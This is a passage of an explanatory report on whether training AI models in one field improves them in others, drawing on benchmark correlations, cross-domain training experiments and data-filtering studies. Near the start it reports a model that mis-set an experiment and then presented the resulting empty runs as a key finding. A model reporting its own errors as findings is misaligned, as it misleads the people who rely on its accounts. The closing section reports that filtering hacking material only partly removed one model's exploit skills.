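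Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results as it would an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Like the technology specialists at IG, it could produce the document but not tell that part of it was wrong.

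In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On average, Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent. Epoch's standard is strict, since an employee whose draft met 82 percent of the requirements would normally revise it. Even so, the contrast with GDPval suggests that models look better when somebody else has already defined the task and collected the files.

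### The common factor in test scores

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Researchers measure this with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study human intelligence. They start with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per test, and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. Then they check whether a single hidden quantity, the common factor, could explain all the correlations.

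In the simplest version, a model's score on each test is the common factor multiplied by that test's "loading", plus something specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose tax and orthopedics correlate at 0.72, tax and law at 0.63, and orthopedics and law at 0.56. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of the tax loading, 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same method gives loadings of 0.8 for orthopedics and 0.7 for law. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores that the factor accounts for, which is 81 percent for tax, 64 percent for orthopedics and 49 percent for law, or about 65 percent on average.

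The figures for real models are even higher. David Ilić analyzed more than a thousand language models in 2023 and found that one factor accounted for 85 percent of the variance in their scores. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues got about 80 percent in 2024 with a related method. In people, the general factor usually accounts for about 40 to 50 percent. The result depends on the models and tests, though. Ryan Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to account for 82 percent of the variance across 29 models and 27 tasks.

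The same correlations would appear even if learning one skill did nothing to improve the others. Suppose three developers have budgets of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. Each spends a tenth of its budget on tax data and a tenth on orthopedic data, and neither kind of data helps with the other subject. Their models score 50, 65 and 80 percent on both exams. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet removing every tax document from the best model's training data would leave its orthopedic score at 80 percent. Real developers differ in much the same way, since those with more money can afford larger networks, more text in every field and more staff to work on weak scores.

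Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1916, when Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that tests can correlate as though they shared one general ability, even when each draws on its own random sample of many small, independent abilities. His explanation is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of shared elements.

Transfer could still partly explain the correlations. To find out, researchers have to change what a model learns in one field and see whether its scores in others change.

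### Uneven abilities

The common factor is also less useful for comparing the best models with each other. Ilić's sample ranged from weak models to strong ones, and a single number predicts a lot over such a wide range. Today's leading models differ little on the common factor, so their particular strengths and weaknesses matter more. Similarly, test scores predict less about workers whom an employer has already selected for high scores.

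Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. On software engineering, Fable led 167 to 164. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in software engineering in GPT-6.2 Astra, although it led overall on their 206 tasks from 11 fields. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index, but they were 17 points apart on the work of Epoch's staff.

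A new model can get worse at something while improving overall. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the testing firm's general index. But on the firm's version of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower, which means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56 percent of the time. Astra also took only 24 steps per task, against 45 for Sol, so its lower score may reflect less work on each task rather than less ability.

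In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single scale can rank AI systems. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, so any overall score depends on how someone weights those goals and environments. They also argue that neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score proves whether a model has broad ability.

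When one common factor accounts for 80 percent of the differences in scores, most reasonable weightings of the tests will put models in nearly the same order. But this holds only for the kinds of tests in the sample, which are almost all tasks on a screen. If half the tests involved drilling into bone, a model without a body would fail that half, whatever it scored on the rest.

### Breadth of training

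The orthopedic scores in this section come from models that learned orthopedics from text. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes that language models have broad knowledge because the public web covers so many subjects. To make a model do well in a particular area of healthcare or finance, he writes, a developer's researchers may have to find or generate large amounts of data on that area and then clean it.

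Developers would have less reason to pay for data in specific fields such as orthopedics if skill in one field readily transferred to another. This isn't proof that transfer is weak, because they might buy the data just to gain the last few points beyond what transfer already provided. When models in Diniz and colleagues' study chose a wrong answer, 61 percent of the time they chose the one most popular with the website's human users. This is another small hint, since models that learned orthopedics from human writing would probably pick up human misconceptions too, though a tempting wrong option might also mislead anyone who reasons well from incomplete knowledge.

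These scores don't isolate the effect of tax training, because none of the studies compared a model with a copy of it trained on tax.

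## Does training a model in one field make it better in others?

Training a model in one field often changes its scores in others, and the change can be a large gain, a loss, or almost nothing. To measure it, researchers train one copy of a model on a single field, leave another copy alone, and give both the same tests in fields the training didn't cover. Because both copies start as the same model, differences in developers' budgets can't explain a gap between their scores, though they could explain correlations between different models' scores.

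No published experiment seems to have trained a model on tax and tested it on orthopedics. Most experiments on transfer between fields have used math, programming and logic puzzles, because a program can score the answers, and most have trained the model with reinforcement learning. A few from 2025 and 2026 use tasks closer to professional work.

### Math, code and puzzles

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5, a publicly downloadable model from Alibaba, in six fields: math, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They trained each copy on 3,000 examples from one field, then tested it in all six. Math, code and science scores rose readily after training in other fields. Logic, simulation and table scores barely rose unless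 the copy had been trained in that same field. The pattern was nearly the same in models with 7 billion and 32 billion adjustable values.

Any gains in other fields came mostly on easier tests and were much smaller on competition math and hard programming problems. Another copy, trained on all six fields together, did about as well in each field as the copy that specialized in it, and sometimes better. This suggests that, at least for fields like these, a developer can train one model in two skills without much interference.

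Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, ran a similar experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version and found more drops in performance. Training on general math problems raised the model's average on logic puzzles from 9.1 to 24.1 percent but lowered its coding average from 67.5 to 60.6 percent. Training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, raised the logic puzzle average almost as much but lowered the coding average to 29.6 percent.

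These averages hide large differences between tests. One of the two puzzle tests uses logic grids, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The original model scored 0.27 percent on it, and training on math, or even on code, raised that to between 21 and 31 percent. But a version that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 31.5 percent with no further training, and math training lowered its score slightly. The original model probably scored so low because of how it laid out its answers, not because of poor logic. The other puzzle test, about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, is better evidence of transfer, since math training raised the instruction-tuned version's score from 10.1 to 25.0 percent. The coding losses also vary by test. After general math training, the original model gained 12 points on one coding test and lost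 26 on the other.

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of more than 100 puzzle generators and used it to train a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
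| Algebra | Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| Algebra | Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | Abstract grid puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Training in almost any other field improved models' math, but very little outside training helped them with games or grid puzzles. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar split. Models trained on logic scored about 97 percent on a logic test, while most models trained on other fields stayed near 30 percent.

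### Training without a right answer

A program can check the answer to a math problem, but it can't check most of the advice a surgeon gives a patient or an accountant gives a client. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one kind of task helps with the other. They started from Qwen3-4B, a small model that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy on 5,000 math problems, using a program to check its final answers. They trained another on 5,000 open-ended chat requests, using a separate model trained on human preferences to score its replies.

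| Test | Before | After math training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Chat training improved math almost as much as math training did, even though nothing in it compared the model's replies with correct answers. This wasn't pure far transfer, because the chat requests covered many subjects and the scoring model may have learned something about what correct answers look like. Math training improved replies to open-ended requests less than half as much as chat training did. A judge model scored that test, but a different judge ranked the copies in the same order. If professional work follows the same pattern, practice on finished tax returns would improve a model's conversations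 with patients less than practice on conversations with clients would.

### From one profession to another

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test of the accountant's case. It compared 18 downloadable models with the versions their developers had started from. One of the 18, Fino1-8B, was trained on finance. After that training, its score fell from 3.3 to 1.3 percent on questions about medical research, from 6.4 to 4.8 percent on legal tasks, and from 64.2 to 48.4 percent on checking statements against tables.

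Fino1 scored lower in medicine and law after its finance training, but its 3 percent on the medical test, PubMedQA, doesn't measure how much medicine it knows. The test has only three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), so guessing would score about 33 percent. A model that scores 3 percent must usually be failing to give an answer the grader can accept. Fino1 also lost 3.8 points on finance itself, and a larger finance model in the study lost 3.6 points on finance and 5.4 points elsewhere. These results show that specialist training can make a model worse across fields, including its own, but not what a well-trained financial model would lose or gain in medicine.

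Hu and colleagues also trained their own copies of a model with 1.5 billion values, each on 40,000 problems. Math training improved coding but lowered scores on a group of tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Training on a mixture of subjects other than math and code improved math but also lowered scores on that group of tests. The researchers think this happened because math and code share a strict, step-by-step form, while medicine and law have little in common even with each other. A simpler reason may be that tests of medicine and law require many facts, and the mixed-subject training supplied few because the researchers had removed questions that only required recalling a fact.

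Other results are more encouraging. *LegalOne* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on legal data alone unexpectedly improved its legal models' general reasoning, on tests that included math. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to estimate hidden quantities in sports from a few observations also made more accurate estimates in healthcare scenarios. However, the same software generated both sets of problems, so they probably resembled each other more than real sports and medicine do.

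Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment on professional work, described in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. A typical successful run took 30 to 40 rounds of using software tools. None of the tasks involved programming. After training, the model solved 26.3 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, up from 20.5 percent. It solved 77 problems that the original had failed, and it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved, so the gain is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of problems.

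The researchers also compared how the model worked before and after training. The share of runs in which it formally tested its code rose from 37.5 to 73.3 percent. It reread less material, and its average repair added 112 lines of code instead of 416. They saw similar changes in office work. In one task, which involved calculating how often a click led to a store visit, the original model inverted the division, got rates above 100 percent, flagged them as strange and continued, while the trained model divided correctly. In another, the original model copied 44 books from a library catalog without checking whether it had reached the end. The trained model compared two views of the file before relying on it.

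The model seems to have carried over working habits rather than facts, since no spreadsheet task could teach it how a particular piece of software works. But the evidence comes from one training run on one model, carried out by employees of Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Before the RL stage, the model had imitated 3,000 successful runs by another AI model, Kimi K2.6, so some of its better habits may have come from imitating Kimi rather than from office work. The study also lacks a comparison with the same amount of programming practice, which would show how much of the possible gain the office tasks produced.

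Training on one job tends to help more with similar jobs. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model that practiced haggling in one simulated marketplace raised its score in another from 0.17 to 0.49. Practice at arranging calendars made it much worse at haggling and at job interviews. *GDPevo* (2026) tested agents that learned reusable skills from five business tasks. When researchers moved the skills between customer records, company planning software and finance, skills drawn from examples lowered scores in five of six cases. Skills the agents formed by reflection lowered scores in only about half, and never by more than a point. However, each comparison used very few tasks, and the largest loss was only five points.

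Practicing a task that looks more like the target task doesn't always help more. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents that practiced Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, did at least as well on simulated household chores as agents that practiced online shopping. Shopping looks more like ordinary life, but Sokoban and the chores may both depend more on planning several moves ahead.

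### Imitation and forgetting

The training method matters as well as the field. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared many models trained on math. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually carried some of their gains over to other tasks, while models fine-tuned on written solutions often got worse at those tasks.

Yin and colleagues also found losses from fine-tuning. After their small model was trained to imitate 5,000 written math solutions, its score fell from 71.6 to 65.8 percent on competition math and from 43.4 to 10.1 percent on graduate-level science. The science questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. Forgetting science can't by itself explain a score below that, so the model, like Fino1, must often have failed to give a usable answer.

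In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) show how a model can learn a bad habit through imitation. They fine-tuned a small model on 1,000 false mathematical claims, each with an example that disproved it. Before this training, the model recognized 27 percent of 347 true theorems as true. Afterward it recognized none and made up "disproofs" instead. Every claim in its training had been false, so it had learned to treat every claim as false. Reinforcement learning, with a program checking whether each disproof worked, raised the share of true theorems it recognized to 65 percent, although every claim in that stage was false too. When the program also gave partial credit, the share reached only 34 percent.

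One likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning pushes a model to reproduce somebody else's text word for word, including features that don't affect whether the answer is right. RL trains the model on its own attempts, so it starts from what the model already does. Consistent with this explanation, *ROSS* (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own successful attempts at math, and the model's scores on code and on following instructions went up. The risk may therefore come more from imitating unfamiliar text than from imitation itself.

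But RL can still make a model worse in other fields. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 were trained with RL on the same math data, one model's score rose and the other's fell on many other tests. The order of training can matter too. In *When Domains Interact*, a model trained on science and then on math scored 12.9 points lower on science than one that had stopped after science. A developer who ended a broad model's training with a long course of tax work would have to test whether its medical answers had gotten worse.

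### Is the training only bringing out what was there?

Surprisingly, playing games can make a model better at algebra. The leading explanation, called elicitation, is that the model had already learned algebra in pretraining, and training on games taught it to use that ability more reliably, perhaps by working step by step or by finishing with a clear answer.

The way RL works makes elicitation likely. Cheng and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 16 times and trained it toward the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all 16 fail, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 56 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁶), while one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6 percent chance. RL is therefore good at making occasional successes frequent, but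 works poorly on problems the model never gets right.

Several results suggest that training can bring out abilities a model already has. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model on games, and its score rose by 21.8 points on algebra but only 3.3 points on a game it hadn't practiced, so it can hardly have learned the algebra from the games. Yin and colleagues' model improved from 58.5 to 83.5 percent on the programming test after training on just 1,000 chat requests, which is far too little material to teach programming. Another 4,000 requests added nothing. Cheng and colleagues review work by others in which random rewards improved models' math scores. This worked well on Qwen models and much less well on others, presumably because Qwen's pretraining included a lot of math.

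Researchers can also test for elicitation by giving the original model more tries at each problem. If training only makes an existing ability more reliable, the original should eventually catch up with the trained model. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the original 7-billion-parameter model did catch up on a hard math competition after 64 tries per problem.

The 32-billion-parameter model is a counterexample, because its original version never caught up with the trained one on the same competition. On logic-grid puzzles, the trained models of both sizes kept their lead. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL mostly brings out existing ability in fields that pretraining covered well, such as math, and teaches new skills in fields that pretraining covered thinly, such as logic grids. The jump from about 30 to 97 percent in *When Domains Interact* also looks like new learning, since only practice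 at logic produced it.

Even if this is true, elicitation could still explain most transfer. Almost all the evidence of new skill comes from the field in which the model practiced. The large gains in other fields are mostly in math and code, which the models had already studied.

One weakness in this argument is that outside researchers can't see what Alibaba trained Qwen on, so they partly infer which fields it knew well from how easily those fields improved. The fields that didn't improve also included some of the hardest tests, so difficulty alone might explain the result. Answer formats add to the uncertainty. Math-trained models in Cheng and colleagues' comparison scored about 1 percent on logic grids, while Li and colleagues' math-trained model, built from the same original model, scored 21 percent on a similar test.

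### What tax training would add

If elicitation explains transfer in the broad model, tax work should strengthen habits that are useful in both jobs, such as reading every document, planning the steps, remembering early requirements and checking the result, but it should not supply facts that tax material doesn't contain.

Suppose that the woman of 78 with the broken hip takes a blood thinner, and that her medical record mentions it once, on page 14. Tax training may have taught the model to reconcile every document before filing, in which case it is more likely to notice the drug and check the surgical plan against it. How long the surgeon should wait after her last dose is a medical fact, and the model could prepare a million returns without learning it. The broad model may remember it from pretraining, and then the accountant's habit makes the surgeon's fact more useful. Without that memory,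 the habit can only help the model notice that it needs to ask. (Whether it could work out the answer by reasoning is a separate question.)

Because medical text is common in pretraining data, tax training might even raise the broad model's scores on written orthopedic cases, if orthopedics behaves like math, code and science did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The losses that Hu and colleagues measured are a reason not to count on this. Any gain would probably be larger on cases that require many steps than on questions that test a single fact.

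Some habits a model learns from accounting could harm patients. If every practice client's file contained everything needed for the return, the model could learn never to ask for more information, and patients' records often have gaps. If every practice problem had one correct figure, the model might give a surgeon a single confident number when it should give a range. Zouak and colleagues' model, which called true theorems false, shows how far a habit learned from one-sided examples can spread. A developer could reduce the danger by including files with missing documents in the training and rewarding the model for asking about them.

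Nobody can yet reliably estimate the overall effect. Apart from the office-work model, the models tested had between 1.5 and 35 billion adjustable values, and the leading developers' models are probably far larger. Many of the tested models were versions of Qwen, which responds unusually well to this kind of training. The training runs were also short, often a few thousand examples. Longer training might not help transfer, because when Hu and colleagues trained on math for longer, the gap between gains in math and gains elsewhere widened before leveling off. Evidence on whether larger models transfer better is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the field they trained on than outside it, while *LegalOne* concludes that larger models carry knowledge across fields better.

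### Attached and integrated skills

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described two extremes for how a model might hold a skill at which it far surpasses people, such as writing very fast code for graphics chips. At one extreme, the skill is like a narrow tool attached to the model. It can't draw deeply on the model's other knowledge, and a developer could split it off into a small, weak model with little loss. At the other extreme, the skill is integrated. The model writes fast code partly by using general abilities and strategies, and with a little practice it can apply what it has learned to a very different field. Greenblatt thought the leading models of the time were much closer to the first extreme in most of their skills, especially those they had trained on heavily, but were shifting toward the second as they improved.

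Training a model in tax accounting would help it in a hospital only if the tax skill were integrated with its other abilities rather than added separately. Whatever the model had learned about evidence, deadlines and risk would then carry over.

The experiments partly support both of Greenblatt's extremes. Zouak and colleagues' small model, trained on a single consumer graphics card, disproved 50 percent of the false claims in their test, while six commercial models scored between 42 and 58 percent. A skill that such a small model can learn doesn't need broad intelligence, as the first extreme implies. Training in other fields also did little for logic, which supports the same extreme. But a purely attached skill would leave the model's other abilities unchanged, and Countdown practice cut the average coding score in Li and colleagues' experiment by more than half. The office-work model is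 the best evidence for integration, because it applied habits of checking and planning to software it had never practiced on. Perhaps general habits integrate more easily than particular techniques do. That would also fit Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements, if checking one's work counts as an element.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.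 A model trained this way can win contests and still lack judgment. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

Some of the experiments resemble the first student's training. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained only on the harder math problems scored 6 points higher on each of two math competitions than one trained on problems of mixed difficulty, but 9 points lower on an easy programming test. The widening gap that Hu and colleagues found also fits this comparison.

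The story of the two students is weaker evidence than it sounds because it has the same selection problem. A person who does very well after 100 hours is probably more talented, and Sutskever credits the second student with an "it" factor. The comparison doesn't show that the first student's extra 9,900 hours damaged their judgment or failed to improve it.

The experiments also don't compare models with people, who do poorly at far transfer. Memory training barely improves people's other abilities, while practicing games nearly doubled a model's algebra score. But most of that gain probably came from the model starting to use algebra it already knew, and a person who had studied algebra might gain much less that way. Sutskever's claim is stronger about how much practice a learner needs. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 10 hours.

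Greenblatt's integrated skill also involves a little practice in the new field before the model has to perform. Most of these experiments tested models without this practice, so they could have missed a benefit that appears only once the model starts to learn. A developer could check for that benefit by also counting how many orthopedic cases a tax-trained copy and a copy without tax training each need to reach a set score.

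## Could a capable reasoner work out orthopedics without being taught any of it?

A model can't learn from tax training how long to wait after the hip patient's last dose of blood thinner. Could it work out the answer by reasoning? A broad model with orthopedics removed would face the same problem throughout the field. It would still know mechanics, chemistry and general biology, and it could reason from them for as long as its developer was willing to pay. It could probably reconstruct a good part of orthopedics this way, but not the parts that depend on details somebody had to observe.

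### The case for deduction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a well-known case for deduction in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and each change carries one bit of data. After about a month and a half they stop, having sent 4,194,304 bits, roughly as much as a small photograph contains. Patterns in the bits suggest a grid. Scientists study it for ten years and end up with two main theories, that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or that it is a set of cells that change according to a fixed rule. More grids follow at ten-year intervals, and people eventually understand the senders well enough to outwit them.

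Yudkowsky argues that people, even Einstein, get very little out of the evidence they have. He writes that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. That limit is generous, because ten bits could single out one possibility in 1,024, and the message in the story could single out one among so many that their number has more than a million digits.

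An X-ray of a broken hip also contains millions of bits. An ideal reasoner who knew that bone thickens where it carries load might learn more from one image than a medical student learns from fifty. It could infer from the thick and thin parts how the patient's weight passes through the joint.

But the scientists in the story needed more data too. After ten years of thought, they still didn't know which theory was right. The first 128 bits of the second grid settled it in about two minutes. The third grid then forced a major change to the surviving theory.

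Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is only that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, perhaps behind Newton's theory. The two theories predict almost exactly the same fall, so a webcam could not show which was correct. A physicist can wait for a better experiment to decide between them, but a surgeon who is unsure where an artery runs has to find out before cutting.

Physics suits deduction unusually well because a few short equations cover an enormous number of observations. Anatomy is harder to deduce because it evolved over a long history, and many of its details could have turned out differently. For example, the nerve that controls most of the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest and back up to the throat, even in a giraffe. Nobody would guess that route from the nerve's job, although somebody who knew how fish are built might be able to explain it.

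### Facts that reasoning cannot reach

Yudkowsky concedes the main objection, that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has zero correlation. The exact condition is statistical independence, which means that the evidence leaves the probability of the fact unchanged.

Take a yes-or-no fact F that is equally likely to be true or false, and let D be everything the model has seen. If F is independent of D, then P(F is true | D) = P(F is true) = 1/2. The model can base its guess only on D and perhaps some random choices, so its guess has a 1/2 chance of being right, no matter how much it reasons.

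If n such facts are also independent of one another, the chance of guessing them all correctly is (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten facts and about 1 in a million for twenty. Questions about the body often have more than two possible answers, which makes the odds worse. If each of ten questions has four equally likely answers, the chance of guessing them all correctly is 4⁻¹⁰, also about 1 in a million.

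The mathematics is correct, but few real facts are completely independent of everything else a broad model has read. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) starts from the distinction Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala drew in 2024 between arbitrary and systematic facts. An arbitrary fact, such as the year a novel came out, follows from no rule, so a model has to see it. Systematic facts follow from rules, so a model can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the two numbers together. Mathematics consists largely of systematic facts, which may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly there. While Uzunoglu and colleagues were working on their paper, leading models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

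Between the two kinds, the researchers place a "frontier" of statements that the training data make more plausible but do not settle. A model that produces such statements will also produce false ones. If each has a probability between α and β of being true, the ratio of true statements to false ones lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). At a probability of 50 percent, the model produces one false statement for every true one, and at 20 percent it produces four false statements for every true one.

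The researchers also trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. Many one-time facts suggest that many other facts are missing from the data, so a model trained on them gives more weight to statements that weren't in its training. This benefit could carry over from one science to another when the training also included data from the second science. A model with orthopedics removed would have no data from that field.

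A chemist can use a model that is wrong four times out of five because a laboratory can test all five formulas, but a surgeon can't try five routes to the same hip.

### Ten facts about a broken hip

In this way, a capable reasoner could partly deduce much of what a surgeon knows about hips. The table lists ten facts that matter for the 78-year-old patient, starting with the easiest to deduce.

| | Fact | What reasoning can supply | What someone has to observe or look up |
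|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing on one leg loads the hip with several times the body's weight | The law of levers | Two distances, which an X-ray can show |
| 2 | Screws hold poorly in porous bone | Mechanics | How porous her bone is |
| 3 | A piece of bone without a blood supply dies | General biology | How long it survives |
| 4 | Bacteria on an implant are hard to clear | General biology: metal has no blood vessels to bring immune cells or drugs | Which bacteria are common, and which drugs kill them |
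| 5 | The broken ends must stay aligned, but slight movement can help them heal | The need for alignment | That movement can help, and how much |
| 6 | Weeks in bed could kill her | The dangers of blood clots, pneumonia and muscle loss | How much risk each day of delay adds |
| 7 | How long to wait after her last dose of blood thinner | The arithmetic | How fast her body clears the drug, and what level is safe |
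| 8 | Where the arteries to the ball of the joint run | Very little | Their course, from dissections or scans |
| 9 | Which sizes implants come in, and which parts fit together | A rough range, from the size of the bone | The manufacturer's catalog |
| 10 | How often repaired and replaced hips fail at her age | Perhaps which fails more often | The records of many patients |

A model could work out the load on a hip from a textbook on cranes, but only if somebody told it how far from the joint the patient's weight and muscles act. When she stands on one leg, her weight pulls the pelvis down on one side of the joint, and muscles on the other side hold it level. If the weight acts 10 centimeters from the joint and the muscles act 5 centimeters from it, the muscles must pull with twice the force of the weight. The joint carries both forces, or about three times the weight.

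The blood thinner is a mixed case. If the body clears half of the drug every 12 hours, a quarter remains after one day and about 6 percent after two. Any capable model can do that calculation, but it can't deduce the 12-hour figure, which researchers had to measure, or how much of the drug is safe during an operation, which doctors learned partly from patients who bled.

A model that knew only mechanics could make a plausible mistake about the fifth fact, and might be confident in it. Many fractures heal by forming a bridge of new bone, which slight movement encourages. But an engineer would probably fix the broken bone as rigidly as possible, because movement is bad for most joints between two parts.

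How much a reasoner can deduce also depends on what other people have already observed. The fourth fact follows easily from modern biology. Surgeons in 1850 were presumably as intelligent as today's, but most of them operated with unwashed hands because they didn't know that microbes cause infection.

A loose filter would leave some of these observations in the training data, since general anatomy books show the arteries of the hip and pharmacology books list how fast the body clears a drug. It would probably remove the failure rates for hip implants, which appear mostly in orthopedic research.

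Partial knowledge may not be enough when an operation depends on getting every fact right. Suppose an operation depends on ten facts, and a model has a 95 percent chance of being right about each of the first four, 70 percent for each of the next three and 10 percent for each of the last three. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right about once in 3,600 attempts. Supplying the last three facts raises its chance to 28 percent, and supplying the last six raises it to 81 percent. These percentages are invented, but a model could explain most of hip surgery well and still be unsafe to follow.

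A sensible model would check rather than guess. It could order a scan of the patient's arteries and consult the implant catalog. Failure rates would be harder to obtain, because examining one patient can't reveal them. A model that used the records of a thousand earlier patients would be learning orthopedics from evidence, as anyone else would.

### Models with a subject removed

Nobody seems to have trained a model on data with only orthopedics removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came close by removing medicine while trying to keep biology. They used a small classifier to find medical words and phrases in a large collection of educational web pages, then trained models from scratch without letting them learn from those words and phrases. The largest had 1.8 billion parameters.

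The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects stayed about the same. The models also answered common health questions in their own words, and another AI model rated those answers about ten times less correct than an unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

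Rathi and Radford also measured how well the models predicted medical text. The largest filtered model predicted it only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The gap widened as the models grew, so within this range larger models showed no sign of making up for the missing text by inference.

But all of these models were tiny by current standards. The smaller ones did so badly on medical exams, even without filtering, that testing them was pointless. Tests of models that can barely reason can't show how much medicine a model could recover by reasoning.

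O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering out text on some sensitive biology topics. They tested the models' knowledge of those topics by presenting each possible answer separately and checking which one the model assigned the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance, but their general abilities were unaffected.

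The researchers then wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when the input included the relevant summary, which supplied the facts they were missing. But the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary at hand, so they tested reading rather than deduction.

Ordinary multiple-choice questions can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the public test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A model with orthopedics removed might likewise gain points on a surgeons' exam by picking up on patterns in how people write the questions and answers.

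Removing a subject from training had a much smaller effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks because anyone would be able to download the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent. The released model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

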